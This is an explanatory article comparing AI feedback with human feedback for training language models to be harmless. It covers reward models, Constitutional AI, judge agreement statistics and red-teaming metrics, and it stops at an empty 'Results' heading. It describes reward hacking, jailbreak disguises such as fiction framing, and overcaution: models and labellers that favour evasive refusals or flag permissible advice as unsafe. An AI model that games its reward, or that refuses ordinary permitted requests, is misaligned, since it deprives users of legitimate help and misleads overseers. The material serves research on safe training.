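# AI feedback compared with human feedback for reducing harmful behaviour in language models

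## How human and AI feedback are used to train a model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. Developers then adjust the models' behaviour, partly with judgments about which responses are good. These judgments are one of the main tools for keeping a model from doing harm. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) uses "harm" to cover both harming the user and helping a user with harmful aims.

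The judgments can come from people or from another language model. When people make them, the usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When a model makes some or all of them, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a term introduced by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Lower cost is a large part of RLAIF's appeal. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he was still revising in September 2026, puts the cost of one human judgment at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that of one judgment by a leading model at less than a cent. The saving is worthwhile only if the cheaper judgments produce an equally safe model. Understanding how to test this fairly requires knowing where in training the judgments are used.

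### Training on human judgments

After its first stage of training, a language model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the 2009 calendar.

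Supervised fine-tuning corrects most of this. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and the model trains on them until it imitates their style. The method works less well for qualities such as harmlessness because they are hard to capture in a single correct response, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People also find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

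The next step is to collect comparisons. The fine-tuned model produces two responses to the same prompt, and a labeller (a person or a model) marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. Comparisons for harmlessness need provocative prompts, because most everyday requests don't lead a model to produce harmful responses. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, a practice known as red teaming, and judged helpfulness in a separate exercise.

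RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of such labels. The model in training, however, writes fresh responses at every step, and nobody can stop to judge them all. Developers therefore train a stand-in for the labellers, the reward model. It is usually a language model whose last layer they have swapped for one that outputs a single number, the score r. The standard assumption, which goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is that the probability of a labeller preferring one response depends only on the gap between the two scores:

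P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss for one pair, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response a score of 2 and the rejected one a score of 1. The gap is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, σ(−1) would be about 0.27 and the loss would be 1.31. Over many pairs, training raises the scores of chosen responses and lowers those of rejected ones. Adding 100 to both scores does not change the loss, which is why Liu and colleagues stress that comparisons can reveal only differences in reward. A response with a high score may still be harmful if the alternatives were worse.

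In the last step the model in training, which researchers call the policy, writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones likelier. Left alone, this goes wrong. The reward model only approximates the labellers, and a policy that chases its scores for long enough finds responses that score well and read badly. Lambert mentions repeated text, switches of language and a surfeit of special characters among the symptoms. The usual remedy is a penalty for drifting from the model with which the step began:

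maximise the average of r(response) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are, and it is zero when they are identical. The program estimates it from the policy's responses. If training has made a response ten times more likely than it was at the start, that response contributes log 10, about 2.3, and the penalty is 2.3β. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the starting model to increase its reward. Most RLHF implementations still use this penalty in 2026, according to Lambert. The penalty matters in any comparison of labellers, since two policies can differ in harmlessness only because one had a weaker penalty or a longer training run.

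Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs to raise the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Here too, the labels can come from people or from a model.

### Replacing the labeller

In its basic form, RLAIF changes only the labelling step of the pipeline. In Bai and colleagues' version, a feedback model receives a text that contains the conversation, a principle for judging it, and two responses labelled A and B, and ends with the words "The answer is:". The model doesn't need to write an answer, because it assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The program takes the log-probabilities of A and B and converts them to probabilities that add up to one.

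A user might ask for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. Response A declines and explains that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, while response B recommends an app for doing it. If the feedback model gives "A" a log-probability of −0.60 and "B" one of −1.45, their probabilities are 0.549 and 0.235. The remaining 0.22 or so belongs to other continuations, which the program ignores. Dividing each probability by their sum, 0.783, gives 0.70 and 0.30, which together form a soft label. A single human choice between two responses normally provides only a hard label, which here would be 1 and 0.

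With a soft label, the loss weighs both outcomes:

loss = −0.7 · log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − 0.3 · log σ(r(B) − r(A))

With a soft label of 0.7, the loss is lowest when σ(r(A) − r(B)) equals 0.7, which happens when A's score exceeds B's by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so training can push the scores of even two nearly equal responses far apart. Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels than from hard ones, as long as the feedback model answered straight away.

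When the feedback model writes out its reasons before answering, the reasoning usually settles on one letter, whose probability is then close to 1. Bai and colleagues therefore clamped the probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent. A 0.98 became a 0.60, and the target gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses shrank to about 0.4. This worked better than leaving the labels alone, but it can give a flagrant case and a fairly doubtful one the same label. Lambert writes that feedback models now commonly reason first and then simply select an answer. He also describes a newer variant in which the model applies a rubric, a checklist made for the particular prompt, instead of a general principle.

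The order of the responses can also affect a model's label. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, an experiment at Google, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) had the model label every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaged the results. If response A gets 0.8 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, its label is 0.7.

The principles come from a constitution, a written list of what the model should look for. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote sixteen for the labelling step and drew one at random for each comparison. The shortest is: "Please choose the response that is the most helpful, honest, and harmless." Others are instructions to avoid preachy or accusatory responses. The harmlessness labels therefore also partly reflected helpfulness and good manners. Bai and colleagues say they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, for research purposes.

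Human labellers also follow instructions, and these affect which responses they reward. Anthropic's earlier work asked crowdworkers only to pick the more harmless response, and they ended up rewarding evasive stock refusals that neither engaged with the question nor gave a reason. Differences between AI and human labels in an experiment may therefore reflect the instructions as much as the kind of labeller, unless both were given the same instructions.

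Constitutional AI, the Anthropic method, replaced human labels for harmlessness with a model's labels but kept human labels for helpfulness. Its reward model learned from 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 model-labelled comparisons for harmlessness. People also wrote the principles, the worked examples in the labelling prompts and 42,496 of the provocative prompts. In the supervised stage, a model already trained for helpfulness through RLHF criticised and rewrote its own responses according to the constitution, and the fine-tuning used the rewritten versions. A policy trained this way therefore differs from an ordinary RLHF policy in its starting point as well as its labels.

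### Measuring harmlessness

Elo scores, which were first used in chess, summarise how often raters prefer one model's responses to another's when they compare the two. In the usual convention, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 percent of these comparisons. As with rewards, only the differences between scores have meaning, so a researcher can set any model's score to zero. An Elo score alone therefore doesn't show how often a model produces harmful responses.

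The harmless rate is the share of responses that raters, judging each one on its own, call harmless. Lee and colleagues preferred it for measuring harmlessness because many of their responses were equally safe and so hard to rank. Its weakness is the opposite of Elo's, because a curt refusal and a thoughtful explanation count the same.

Later studies often also report an attack success rate and an over-refusal rate. To measure the attack success rate, researchers send the model requests for harmful content, often disguised, for example as fiction or as a question from a supposed expert, and calculate the share for which the model provides the content. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Researchers tend to measure it with harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program.

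Bai and colleagues note that an assistant which answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but useless. The table shows how a model that refuses everything would fare.

| Measure | Score of a model that refuses everything |
|---|---|
| Harmless rate | Close to 100%, unless raters count some refusals as harmful |
| Attack success rate | 0%, the best possible |
| Over-refusal rate | 100%, the worst possible |
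| Helpfulness Elo | At or near the bottom |
| Harmlessness Elo, raters asked only which response is more harmless | At or near the top |
| Harmlessness Elo, raters told to prefer an explanation when both responses are harmless | Above models that comply with harmful requests, below models that decline and explain |

The last two rows describe the same model and the same responses. For the comparisons in *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic told its raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, which it had not told earlier raters to do. The paper suggests that this explains why a model trained on the older human labels showed a much smaller lead in harmlessness than it had before. Elo scores from studies with different instructions are not directly comparable.

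### What "matching human feedback" can mean

Some claims that AI feedback matches human feedback rest on comparing the labels. Lee and colleagues convert each soft label into a single choice, so that 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B becomes a vote for A, and count how often that vote matches the human one. Agreement is easy to measure because it doesn't require training a policy. But this method treats the human label as correct by definition, so the AI labeller can at best equal the human labellers. Where the human labellers preferred evasive answers, an AI labeller that disagreed with them might have provided better training feedback.

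Agreement with human preferences also does not reliably predict the results of training. Lee and colleagues trained two reward models for summarising on different sets of AI labels. One predicted held-out human preferences correctly 77.9 percent of the time and the other 74.2 percent, but the less accurate one produced the better policy.

Other claims compare the trained policies. To test these, researchers train one policy on human labels and another on AI labels, keep everything else as equal as they can, and have people rate how harmless the responses are. This is closer to what a developer wants to know. But a model that refuses every request would easily score well on harmlessness, and so would a policy that the AI labels had only made more cautious, though to a lesser degree.

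The hardest claim to support is that the two policies are equally harmless at the same level of helpfulness. Researchers have to measure both qualities in the same models, preferably at several points in training, because both shift as training goes on. Bai and colleagues did this for their 52-billion-parameter models, plotting harmlessness Elo against helpfulness Elo at successive stages, so readers can see which kind of training gave the less harmful model at a given level of helpfulness. Lee and colleagues trained separate policies for helpful and for harmless dialogue, and reported a win rate for the helpful ones and a harmless rate for the harmless ones. They did not report matching helpfulness scores for the harmless policies, so a higher harmless rate could mean that a policy judged requests better or that it refused more of them.

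## How far models and people agree about harm, and how labelling errors reach the trained model

Since 2025, researchers have published many studies of how closely models agree with people, or with one another, about harm. Agreement rates can mislead, because the trained model's behaviour depends on which pairs a labeller gets wrong as well as how many.

### The first tests

Bai and colleagues tested language models on 438 comparisons to find out whether AI feedback was worth trying. Each comparison was a conversation with two possible final responses, one of which Anthropic's researchers had marked as better. Of these, 221 came from an earlier paper, and models already chose correctly in well over 90 percent of them, so the team wrote 217 harder ones. Most of the new comparisons concerned subtle harms, and some paired an evasive response with a harmless and helpful one, with the evasive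 response counted as wrong.

Bai and colleagues compared the language models with reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. A reward model's choice was the response it scored higher, while a language model chose by answering a multiple-choice question. Larger language models did better, and writing out their reasoning first (chain of thought) helped considerably. Averaging over five chains of thought helped slightly more. Bai and colleagues judged that the language models were becoming competitive with the reward models, and expected models with more than 52 billion parameters to reach that level.

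The test put the reward model trained on human labels at a slight disadvantage. Crowdworkers were rewarding evasive replies when those labels were collected, so a model that learned faithfully from them would lose points on the items about evasiveness. The 438 comparisons also cover helpfulness and honesty, and they measure how closely each judge agreed with Anthropic's researchers. It is sensible to want that agreement from a labeller, but it is a narrower goal than being right about harm.

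In a second test, models judged whether the assistant had behaved harmfully in each of 254 conversations. Worked examples and chain of thought again helped. The team kept only conversations that both the crowdworker and an independent reviewer had placed at an extreme of the harmfulness scale. This makes the reference answers trustworthy but removes every case people hesitated over.

Lee and colleagues took crowdworkers' choices as the standard and tested how often PaLM 2 Large, the largest in a family of Google models, picked the same response. They tried ten prompts on about a tenth of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. The model agreed with the crowdworker on 69.2 to 72.1 percent of pairs, where chance would give 50 percent. The plainest prompt, which just asked for the more harmful response, reached 69.4 percent. Adding two worked examples gave the best result, 72.1 percent, and the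 most elaborate prompt, with detailed instructions, reasoning and two examples, gave the worst, 69.2 percent. With about 4,000 pairs, sampling error alone is about 1.5 percentage points either way, so the exact ranking of the prompts means little.

They varied the labeller's size only for summaries of Reddit posts. For each pair, they also swapped the order of the two summaries and checked whether the model still chose the summary in the same position, which would mean it was following the order and not the text.

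| Labeller | Agreement with people | Chose the same position after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% | 18% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 73.8% | 21% |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 62.7% | 56% |

When the large model chose the same position in both orders, it nearly always chose the first, while the two smaller models chose the second. A rough calculation suggests that this position bias accounts for much of the effect of model size. If the labels on the affected pairs were no better than chance, agreement on the remaining pairs would be about 84, 80 and 79 percent, from the largest model to the smallest, and the gap between the largest and smallest would shrink from 15 points to about five.

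More computation did not always improve agreement. When Lee and colleagues sampled sixteen chains of reasoning per summary pair and averaged the results, agreement fell from 78.0 percent to as little as 72.8 percent as they made the sampling more random. Bai and colleagues had found a small gain from a similar method, using different models on a different task.

### How often people agree with each other

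Whether an agreement rate of 72 percent is poor or excellent depends on how often two people would agree about the same pairs. For the summaries, Lee and colleagues cite an estimate of 73 to 77 percent agreement between human annotators, close to the large model's 78 percent. But they tested the model only on pairs where the annotator expressed high confidence, which are presumably easier. If the human estimate covers all pairs, the comparison overstates the model's performance relative to people. They give no human figure for the harmlessness pairs.

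Other studies have found different levels of human agreement on harm. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), the Anthropic project that supplied many of the provocative prompts in *Constitutional AI*, had additional raters review 500 attacks on each of two models. The raters agreed poorly on whether the attacks had succeeded. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 participants rated the harmfulness of responses on a five-point scale and reached a high Krippendorff's alpha of 0.799, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

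Even there, agreement depended on which model had written the responses, from 0.818 for GPT-4o to 0.534 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Stock refusals seem to be one cause. They had their own code, 0, below the 1 for "not at all harmful", and where they were common, more than half of the disagreements were between 0 and 1. Those disagreements are about how to classify a refusal, not about whether a response is dangerous.

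Agreement also depends on the instructions labellers receive. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the Anthropic dataset that Lee and colleagues used, found that the crowdworkers had received no clear guidelines on what counts as harmless. Most took harm to mean something racist, violent or illegal. Others wrote prompts that could hardly lead to harm, such as a question about whether time flows only forward. Two careful workers could easily choose differently without either making a mistake, and some of their disagreement will reflect different values. Matching 72 percent of such labels may therefore be close to the best that any labeller could do.

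People's errors are not always random, either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that people's harm ratings for prompts with the same meaning but different wording could differ by 100 points, because the raters were responding to how alarming the text sounded. The paper also notes that an ordinary annotator may lack the knowledge to judge technical content about nuclear reactors or software exploits, but will rate it anyway.

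### Current models as judges of safety

Most studies from 2025 and 2026 test models as judges in safety evaluations, where their verdicts are used for scoring rather than training. The task is nearly the same as labelling training data. Researchers who use a model as a judge often justify the choice with a raw agreement rate. For example, *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) cites earlier work that put GPT-4o's agreement with human safety judgments at about 80 percent.

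Raw agreement can mislead badly when one answer is much commoner than the other. Two judges who each call 95 percent of responses safe, at random and without reading them, will agree 90.5 percent of the time. Chance-corrected measures such as alpha and Cohen's kappa remove this effect. Kappa is

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

and for the two careless judges it is zero. In Lee and colleagues' harmlessness test the chance rate is about 50 percent, so 72.1 percent corresponds to a kappa of about 0.44.

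The difference is large in practice. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), six models judged the same responses. The models were Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Cohere's Command A. One set of 300 responses dealt with automated decisions and with advice in regulated fields such as finance. Another set of 56 dealt with violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. The judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each response, and the table shows how much they agreed on four of these, in English.

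| Question | Advice and decisions: raw agreement, alpha | Violence and crime: raw agreement, alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Is the response safe? | 73.8%, −0.04 | 92.0%, 0.60 |
| Does it refuse? | 99.8%, 0.40 | 95.5%, 0.90 |
| Does it give warnings? | 82.2%, 0.13 | 80.6%, 0.52 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 85.4%, 0.19 | 53.8%, 0.03 |

The six models agreed no better than chance on whether a piece of advice was safe. They agreed much more on violence, but that test was easier because most of the responses were refusals, which are easy to spot, or standard disclaimers.

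Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice responses unsafe, on the ground that a language model should not give such advice in a regulated field, while the other judges mostly called them safe. When five of six judges almost always choose "safe" and the sixth usually chooses "unsafe", raw agreement stays fairly high but alpha falls to about zero. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels to show who was right, but they read a sample of Gemini's verdicts and found that it overlooked missing warnings, for example when a response stated somebody's likely credit score without one. In one case Gemini called a response safe in English but called its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings, although the English version lacked them too.

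Models do better on tests with fixed right answers. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built 450 safety items, each with one correct response among four, and checked them all by hand. Guessing would score 25 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88.1 percent, Claude Opus 4 89.5 percent, and the best specialised reward models about 97 percent. However, the correct response in each item is the only one that doesn't comply with the request, so a judge that always preferred refusals would also score very well. The result shows that current models recognise when to refuse, but it is weaker evidence of whether they can tell when refusal is unnecessary.

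Models that score well can also become unreliable when their inputs or instructions change. *Reward Auditor* (2025) altered the inputs in the safety parts of *RewardBench 2* and of another benchmark, and found serious weaknesses in nearly all the reward models it tested. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, altered the judge's instructions instead. They reworded the safety policy without changing its meaning, shifted it from strict to lenient, and checked whether verdicts were unstable only in truly ambiguous cases. On their measure, some judges were about ten times as reliable as others, a difference that ordinary accuracy scores did not show. They studied the safety of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks, but a constitution is also a written policy, and a labeller could be just as sensitive to its wording.

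Since 2022, the best models have become much better at recognising plainly harmful requests. Newer studies have also found weaknesses that the early tests could not have shown, because those tests contained few questions about professional advice and reported only averages. Most of the six judges in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study are small or older models, so the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better.

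### What an agreement rate implies

Suppose each pair has a correct answer. People choose it with probability p and a model chooses it with probability q. If their errors are independent, they agree either because both are right or because both are wrong:

agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

With p = 0.80 and agreement of 0.72, this becomes 0.72 = 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), which gives q ≈ 0.87. The model is therefore right more often than the people, even though it disagrees with them on 28 percent of pairs. This estimate depends heavily on how accurate the people are.

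| People are right on | A model that agrees with them on 72% of pairs is right on |
|---|---|
| 72% | 100% |
| 75% | 94% |
| 80% | 87% |
| 85% | 81% |
| 90% | 78% |

The worse the human labels are, the better the model must be to reach the same agreement, so an agreement rate in the low seventies does not by itself show that AI feedback is inferior. When two people label the same pairs, the formula also gives an estimate of p, because two equally accurate labellers with independent errors agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If they agreed on 77 percent of pairs, each would be correct about 87 percent of the time.

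All of this rests on independence. Let b be the share of pairs on which the people and the model are both wrong. Whatever the relation between their errors, it is then true that

agreement = p + q − 1 + 2b

Models with the same 72 percent agreement with people can differ widely in accuracy. If people are right on 80 percent of pairs (p = 0.80), the model's accuracy q equals 0.92 − 2b, where b is the share of pairs that both get wrong. If the model never repeats a human error, b is 0 and the model is right on 92 percent of pairs. If it repeats every human error, b is 0.20 and it is right on only 52 percent, barely better than chance.

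People and models seem likely to make some of the same labelling errors, because language models learn from text that people wrote and both kinds of labeller respond to surface features. People's harm ratings change with the wording of a prompt, and earlier research cited by Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that apologetic or wordy phrasing swayed models' safety verdicts. These are separate studies on separate material, so they cannot show how large b is, but they make independence a poor default assumption. The 87 percent in the example assumes that the errors are unrelated.

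Lee and colleagues ran one direct test of whether closer agreement with people produces a better policy, again on summaries. They labelled the same data with two prompts, whose labels agreed with people 76.1 and 78.0 percent of the time, and trained a policy on each set. Raters preferred the policy from the second set 59 percent of the time, a surprisingly large effect for a difference of about two points in agreement. The second prompt may have corrected errors that mattered, but two policies are too few to tell, and Lee and colleagues call for more rigorous experiments.

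### Random and systematic errors in training

In an invented example, labeller H is right on 75 percent of every kind of pair. Labeller M is right 95 percent of the time on four-fifths of the pairs. On the remaining fifth, say questions about money and medicine, it tends to choose confident answers without warnings and is right only 10 percent of the time. Overall, M is right on 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 10 = 78 percent of pairs, so it is the better labeller by the usual measure.

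A reward model trained on many labels of one kind does not copy them one by one. As with the soft labels described earlier, its loss is lowest when the gap between the scores of the better and the worse response equals the log-odds of the labels:

gap = log(s / (1 − s))

where s is the share of labels that favour the better response. For H, s is 0.75 everywhere and the gap is log 3, or 1.10. The reward model is less sure than it should be, but it prefers the better response in every kind of case. For M the gap is log 19, or 2.94, in four-fifths of cases and log(1/9), or −2.20, in the rest. The reward model has learned to prefer the worse response on a fifth of cases, and quite firmly.

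More data helps correct H's mistakes but not M's. If H gives 25 labels on the same kind of choice, the majority will be right more than 99 percent of the time. On the fifth of choices that M tends to get wrong, the majority of its labels will almost always be wrong, whether there are 25 or 25,000.

The last stage of training widens the difference. The objective given earlier weighs reward against a penalty β for drifting from the starting model. The policy that best meets this objective multiplies the starting odds of the better response over the worse one by e^(gap/β). Suppose each prompt has only two possible responses, one harmless and one harmful, and the starting model picks each half the time. The table shows how often the trained policy would give the harmful one.

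| Penalty β | Policy trained on H's labels | Policy trained on M's labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.25 | about 1% | 20% |

With a strong penalty, M's policy is slightly safer than H's. As the penalty weakens, H's policy becomes almost harmless, because even a weak training signal in favour of harmless responses is enough if training can change the policy far enough. M's policy still gives harmful responses 20 percent of the time, nearly all of them to questions about money or medicine, which it almost always answers harmfully. An evaluation with few such questions would rank M's policy first.

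The example assumes that the reward model can distinguish the bad fifth from the rest. If it could not, it would learn a single gap of about 1.27 from the 78 percent average, and would do better than H's everywhere. Such a failure is plausible when the errors follow no recognisable feature of the text, but a good reward model does pick up errors tied to a subject, a language or a style of writing.

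### Are human labels noisy and AI labels biased?

Many practitioners think that people's labels contain random noise while a model's contain consistent bias. If they are right, human feedback would resemble H, AI feedback would resemble M, and agreement rates would make AI feedback look safer than it is.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of assistants that keep a memory of earlier tasks, checked a Claude Sonnet 3.5 safety judge against human annotation of 855 pairs of responses. The judge caught 95 to 100 percent of the responses that the human annotation marked as unsafe, but only 50 to 69 percent of the responses it flagged were unsafe by the human standard. Nearly all of its errors were false alarms, which may be tolerable in an evaluation because someone can review the flagged responses. A policy trained on such verdicts would learn to avoid a good deal of harmless behaviour,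 and the rate of harmless responses would not reveal the problem.

*aipsy-judge* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the psychological safety of chatbots. It finds that disagreement between model judges is structured rather than random, and argues against averaging their scores when one judge is an outlier on the most dangerous cases.

The first half of the claim is less well supported. Crowdworkers consistently rewarded evasive refusals, and the policies learned to be evasive. Harm ratings also change systematically with a prompt's wording, so an attacker could exploit this by choosing mild words. Crowdworkers do differ from one another, though. One worker's quirk affects only that worker's labels, and another worker may lean the other way. But a misleading instruction affects every worker's labels, and a single model that labels the whole dataset brings its quirks to every pair.

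AI labels contain noise too, and randomisation can turn some of a model's biases into noise. A labeller may favour whichever response comes first, but if the program shuffles the order, this bias favours better and worse responses equally often. It still wastes labels, but it doesn't teach the reward model a false preference. Lee and colleagues averaged over both orders, which cancels much of the bias. Similarly, Bai and colleagues drew a principle at random for every comparison and found that the resulting reward model was more robust than one built on a single principle, perhaps because the quirks of any one wording affected only some of the labels.

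Shuffling works only for features unrelated to the content, so it can't remove a labeller's leniency towards financial advice. To find that kind of error, developers have to measure agreement separately for each subject and have someone competent check each part. A single labeller applied to a whole dataset needs a closer search for patterns in its mistakes than a varied crowd does, although it is too simple to describe people as noisy and models as biased.

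### Do the labeller and the policy share blind spots?

In Constitutional AI, the feedback model and the policy both came from Anthropic's series of pretrained models. A labeller from the same series as the policy may miss the very harms that the policy tends to produce.

By the arithmetic above, this problem can be mild or severe. If the labeller cannot tell harmful from harmless responses in some area, it is right half the time, the gap is zero, and training leaves the policy's behaviour there roughly unchanged. If the labeller prefers the harmful response, perhaps because it sounds fluent and confident, training makes that response more common.

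Agreement studies are not well suited to detecting either. Lee and colleagues tested PaLM 2 on responses from Anthropic's models, so their 72 percent agreement figure would not reflect any weakness specific to PaLM 2 judging its own responses.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues' data may include such a case, though they did not design the study to look for one. GPT-4o Mini wrote all the responses and was also one of the six judges. It gave all 300 of its pieces of advice the same safety verdict in all six languages, and the pattern of agreement implies that the verdict was "safe". A blind spot shared by writer and judge would produce this result. But Command A, Llama and Gemma, from three other companies, also gave nearly all of the responses a single verdict. If this was an error, most of the models shared it, and choosing a labeller from another developer would probably not have removed it. Choosing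 Claude Haiku 4.5 as the labeller would have made a difference, but in a majority vote the other models would have overruled it.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the benefit of combining safeguards depends on whether their failures are independent. Ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if their failures coincide perfectly. The same reasoning applies to panels of model judges. Three judges who are each right 80 percent of the time give a correct majority in 89.6 percent of cases if their errors are independent, and in 80 percent if they always err together. In earlier research on psychosis that *aipsy-judge* cites, a jury of models reached a kappa of 0.74 and its best single member 0.75, so the jury did no better than that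 member alone. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore treats both accuracy and the correlation between judges' errors as part of a judge's reliability.

Dung and Mai also note that RLAIF has worked even when the labeller and policy started from the same model. This counts against the worry, since it suggests that a model can recognise faults in responses it might have written itself. However, the result comes from Lee and colleagues' experiments, and those that used a labeller the same size as the policy covered summaries and helpful dialogue. A labeller can tell that a summary is clumsy from the text alone, but it cannot recognise many harms without the relevant medical or technical knowledge.

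Using unrelated models also has a drawback. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model can work much less well in RLHF when it comes from a different model family than the policy. This finding is about the reward model, not the labeller, so a developer could still use an outside model's labels, which would reflect that model's blind spots, to train a reward model from the policy's own family.

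Human labellers are only a partial remedy because they have blind spots too. A crowdworker may miss a danger in a page of chemistry that a language model would recognise at once, but may immediately notice that a reply to a distressed person is cold. The quantity b in the formula above is the overlap between the two sets of blind spots. Measuring it requires labels from people and a model, along with reliable expert answers, all for the same pairs. Bai and colleagues came close with 438 comparisons that had reference answers and were judged by both people and models, but they reported how often each judge was right, not which comparisons each got wrong.

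## Anthropic's 2022 experiment with written principles

In December 2022, Bai and colleagues moved from testing a model's judgments to training on them. Their *Constitutional AI* experiment compares four kinds of model, all built from Anthropic's own pretrained models of up to 52 billion parameters:

- The **helpful-only model** went through RLHF on human labels for helpfulness.
- The **human-feedback model** went through RLHF on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness.
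- The **revision model** learned by imitation from responses that the helpful-only model had criticised and rewritten.
- The **AI-feedback model** began as the revision model and then went through reinforcement learning on human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness.

The main evidence on whether AI labels can replace human ones is how the model trained on AI feedback compares with the one trained on human feedback. That comparison depends on what the human labels were like.

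### The human labels

The human labels came from an earlier Anthropic project, which Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, published that April. Crowdworkers tried to make a model misbehave in conversation and saw two possible responses at each turn. They continued the conversation with the more harmful response, and Anthropic treated the other as the preferred one in training.

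This let the workers pursue an attack as far as possible, but it left few examples of good behaviour. The conversations usually deteriorated after the first turn, and the labels recorded only which of two responses was less bad. Bai and colleagues thought that a model could probably earn a very good harmlessness score by replying "I can't answer that." They would have preferred a model that explains its objection and tries to talk the user out of the plan, which they called a hostage negotiator, but they could hardly train one on this data.

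The experiment also compared AI feedback with human feedback of modest quality. At one point about 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80 percent of the human data, and Anthropic chose workers for the quality of their writing without checking their judgments. When the researchers labelled about 320 of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The sample mixed helpfulness with harmlessness, so the figure for harmlessness alone could be higher or lower.

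### Stage one: criticism and revision

The first stage of Constitutional AI produces better responses for a model to imitate. In a worked example from the December paper by Bai and colleagues, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the helpful-only model recommends going when the store is busy and taking small items such as candy and batteries.

The program then adds an instruction to criticise the response. The model writes that the response gives practical advice on committing a crime, and that petty theft can harm store employees and people on low incomes. The program then adds a second instruction, to rewrite the response. In the new version, the model describes stealing as unethical and illegal, advises against it, and suggests assistance programmes or food banks for someone who cannot afford groceries.

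Three more rounds follow and achieve much less. In the second round, the model describes the new response as perfect and barely changes it. In the third, it suggests a warning that theft is illegal, which the response already contains, and the rewrite adds a plea not to commit a crime. In the fourth, its criticism is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, so the last rewrite leaves out the law and adds advice to treat others ethically and with respect. One of the sixteen principles for this stage is about suitability for children, and the program probably drew it for that round.

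Bai and colleagues found that the model's first rewrite of its response almost always removed most of the harm, although its criticisms of the response were often inaccurate or overstated. Sometimes the model wrote a criticism when it should have written a rewrite, so the researchers put worked examples of both in the prompt.

The researchers ran the procedure on 182,831 red-team prompts. Crowdworkers had written about a quarter of these, and a language model wrote the other 140,335 in imitation. Four rewrites per prompt produced about 731,000 rewritten responses. The researchers then created the revision model by fine-tuning a pretrained model on the rewrites from all four rounds. The training data also included the helpful-only model's responses to 135,296 ordinary requests, which helped the revision model stay useful.

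### Stage two: labels from a model

In the second stage, the revision model writes two responses to each red-team prompt, and a feedback model chooses between them according to a randomly drawn principle. For the grocery question, both responses would now probably be refusals. The label would then depend on which refusal was more polite or better explained, and much less on which was dangerous.

At other times both responses are harmful. In one of the worked examples for the labeller, the question is about drugs used in sexual assault, and both responses give the information. The model reasoning supplied with the example is that both are bad, but one is better because it at least mentions that the practice is illegal. Choosing that one is reasonable, but it raises the score of a response that no developer would want.

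Bai and colleagues tried two labellers, a pretrained language model that answered straight away and the helpful-only model, which reasoned step by step before choosing. Each produced one comparison per prompt. They mixed these comparisons with the human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and used the reward model to train the revision model further.

Anthropic also trained new helpful-only and human-feedback models, which made the comparison fairer than reusing its April models would have. All the reinforcement-learning runs used the same settings and the same set of nearly 1.3 million prompts.

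### Results

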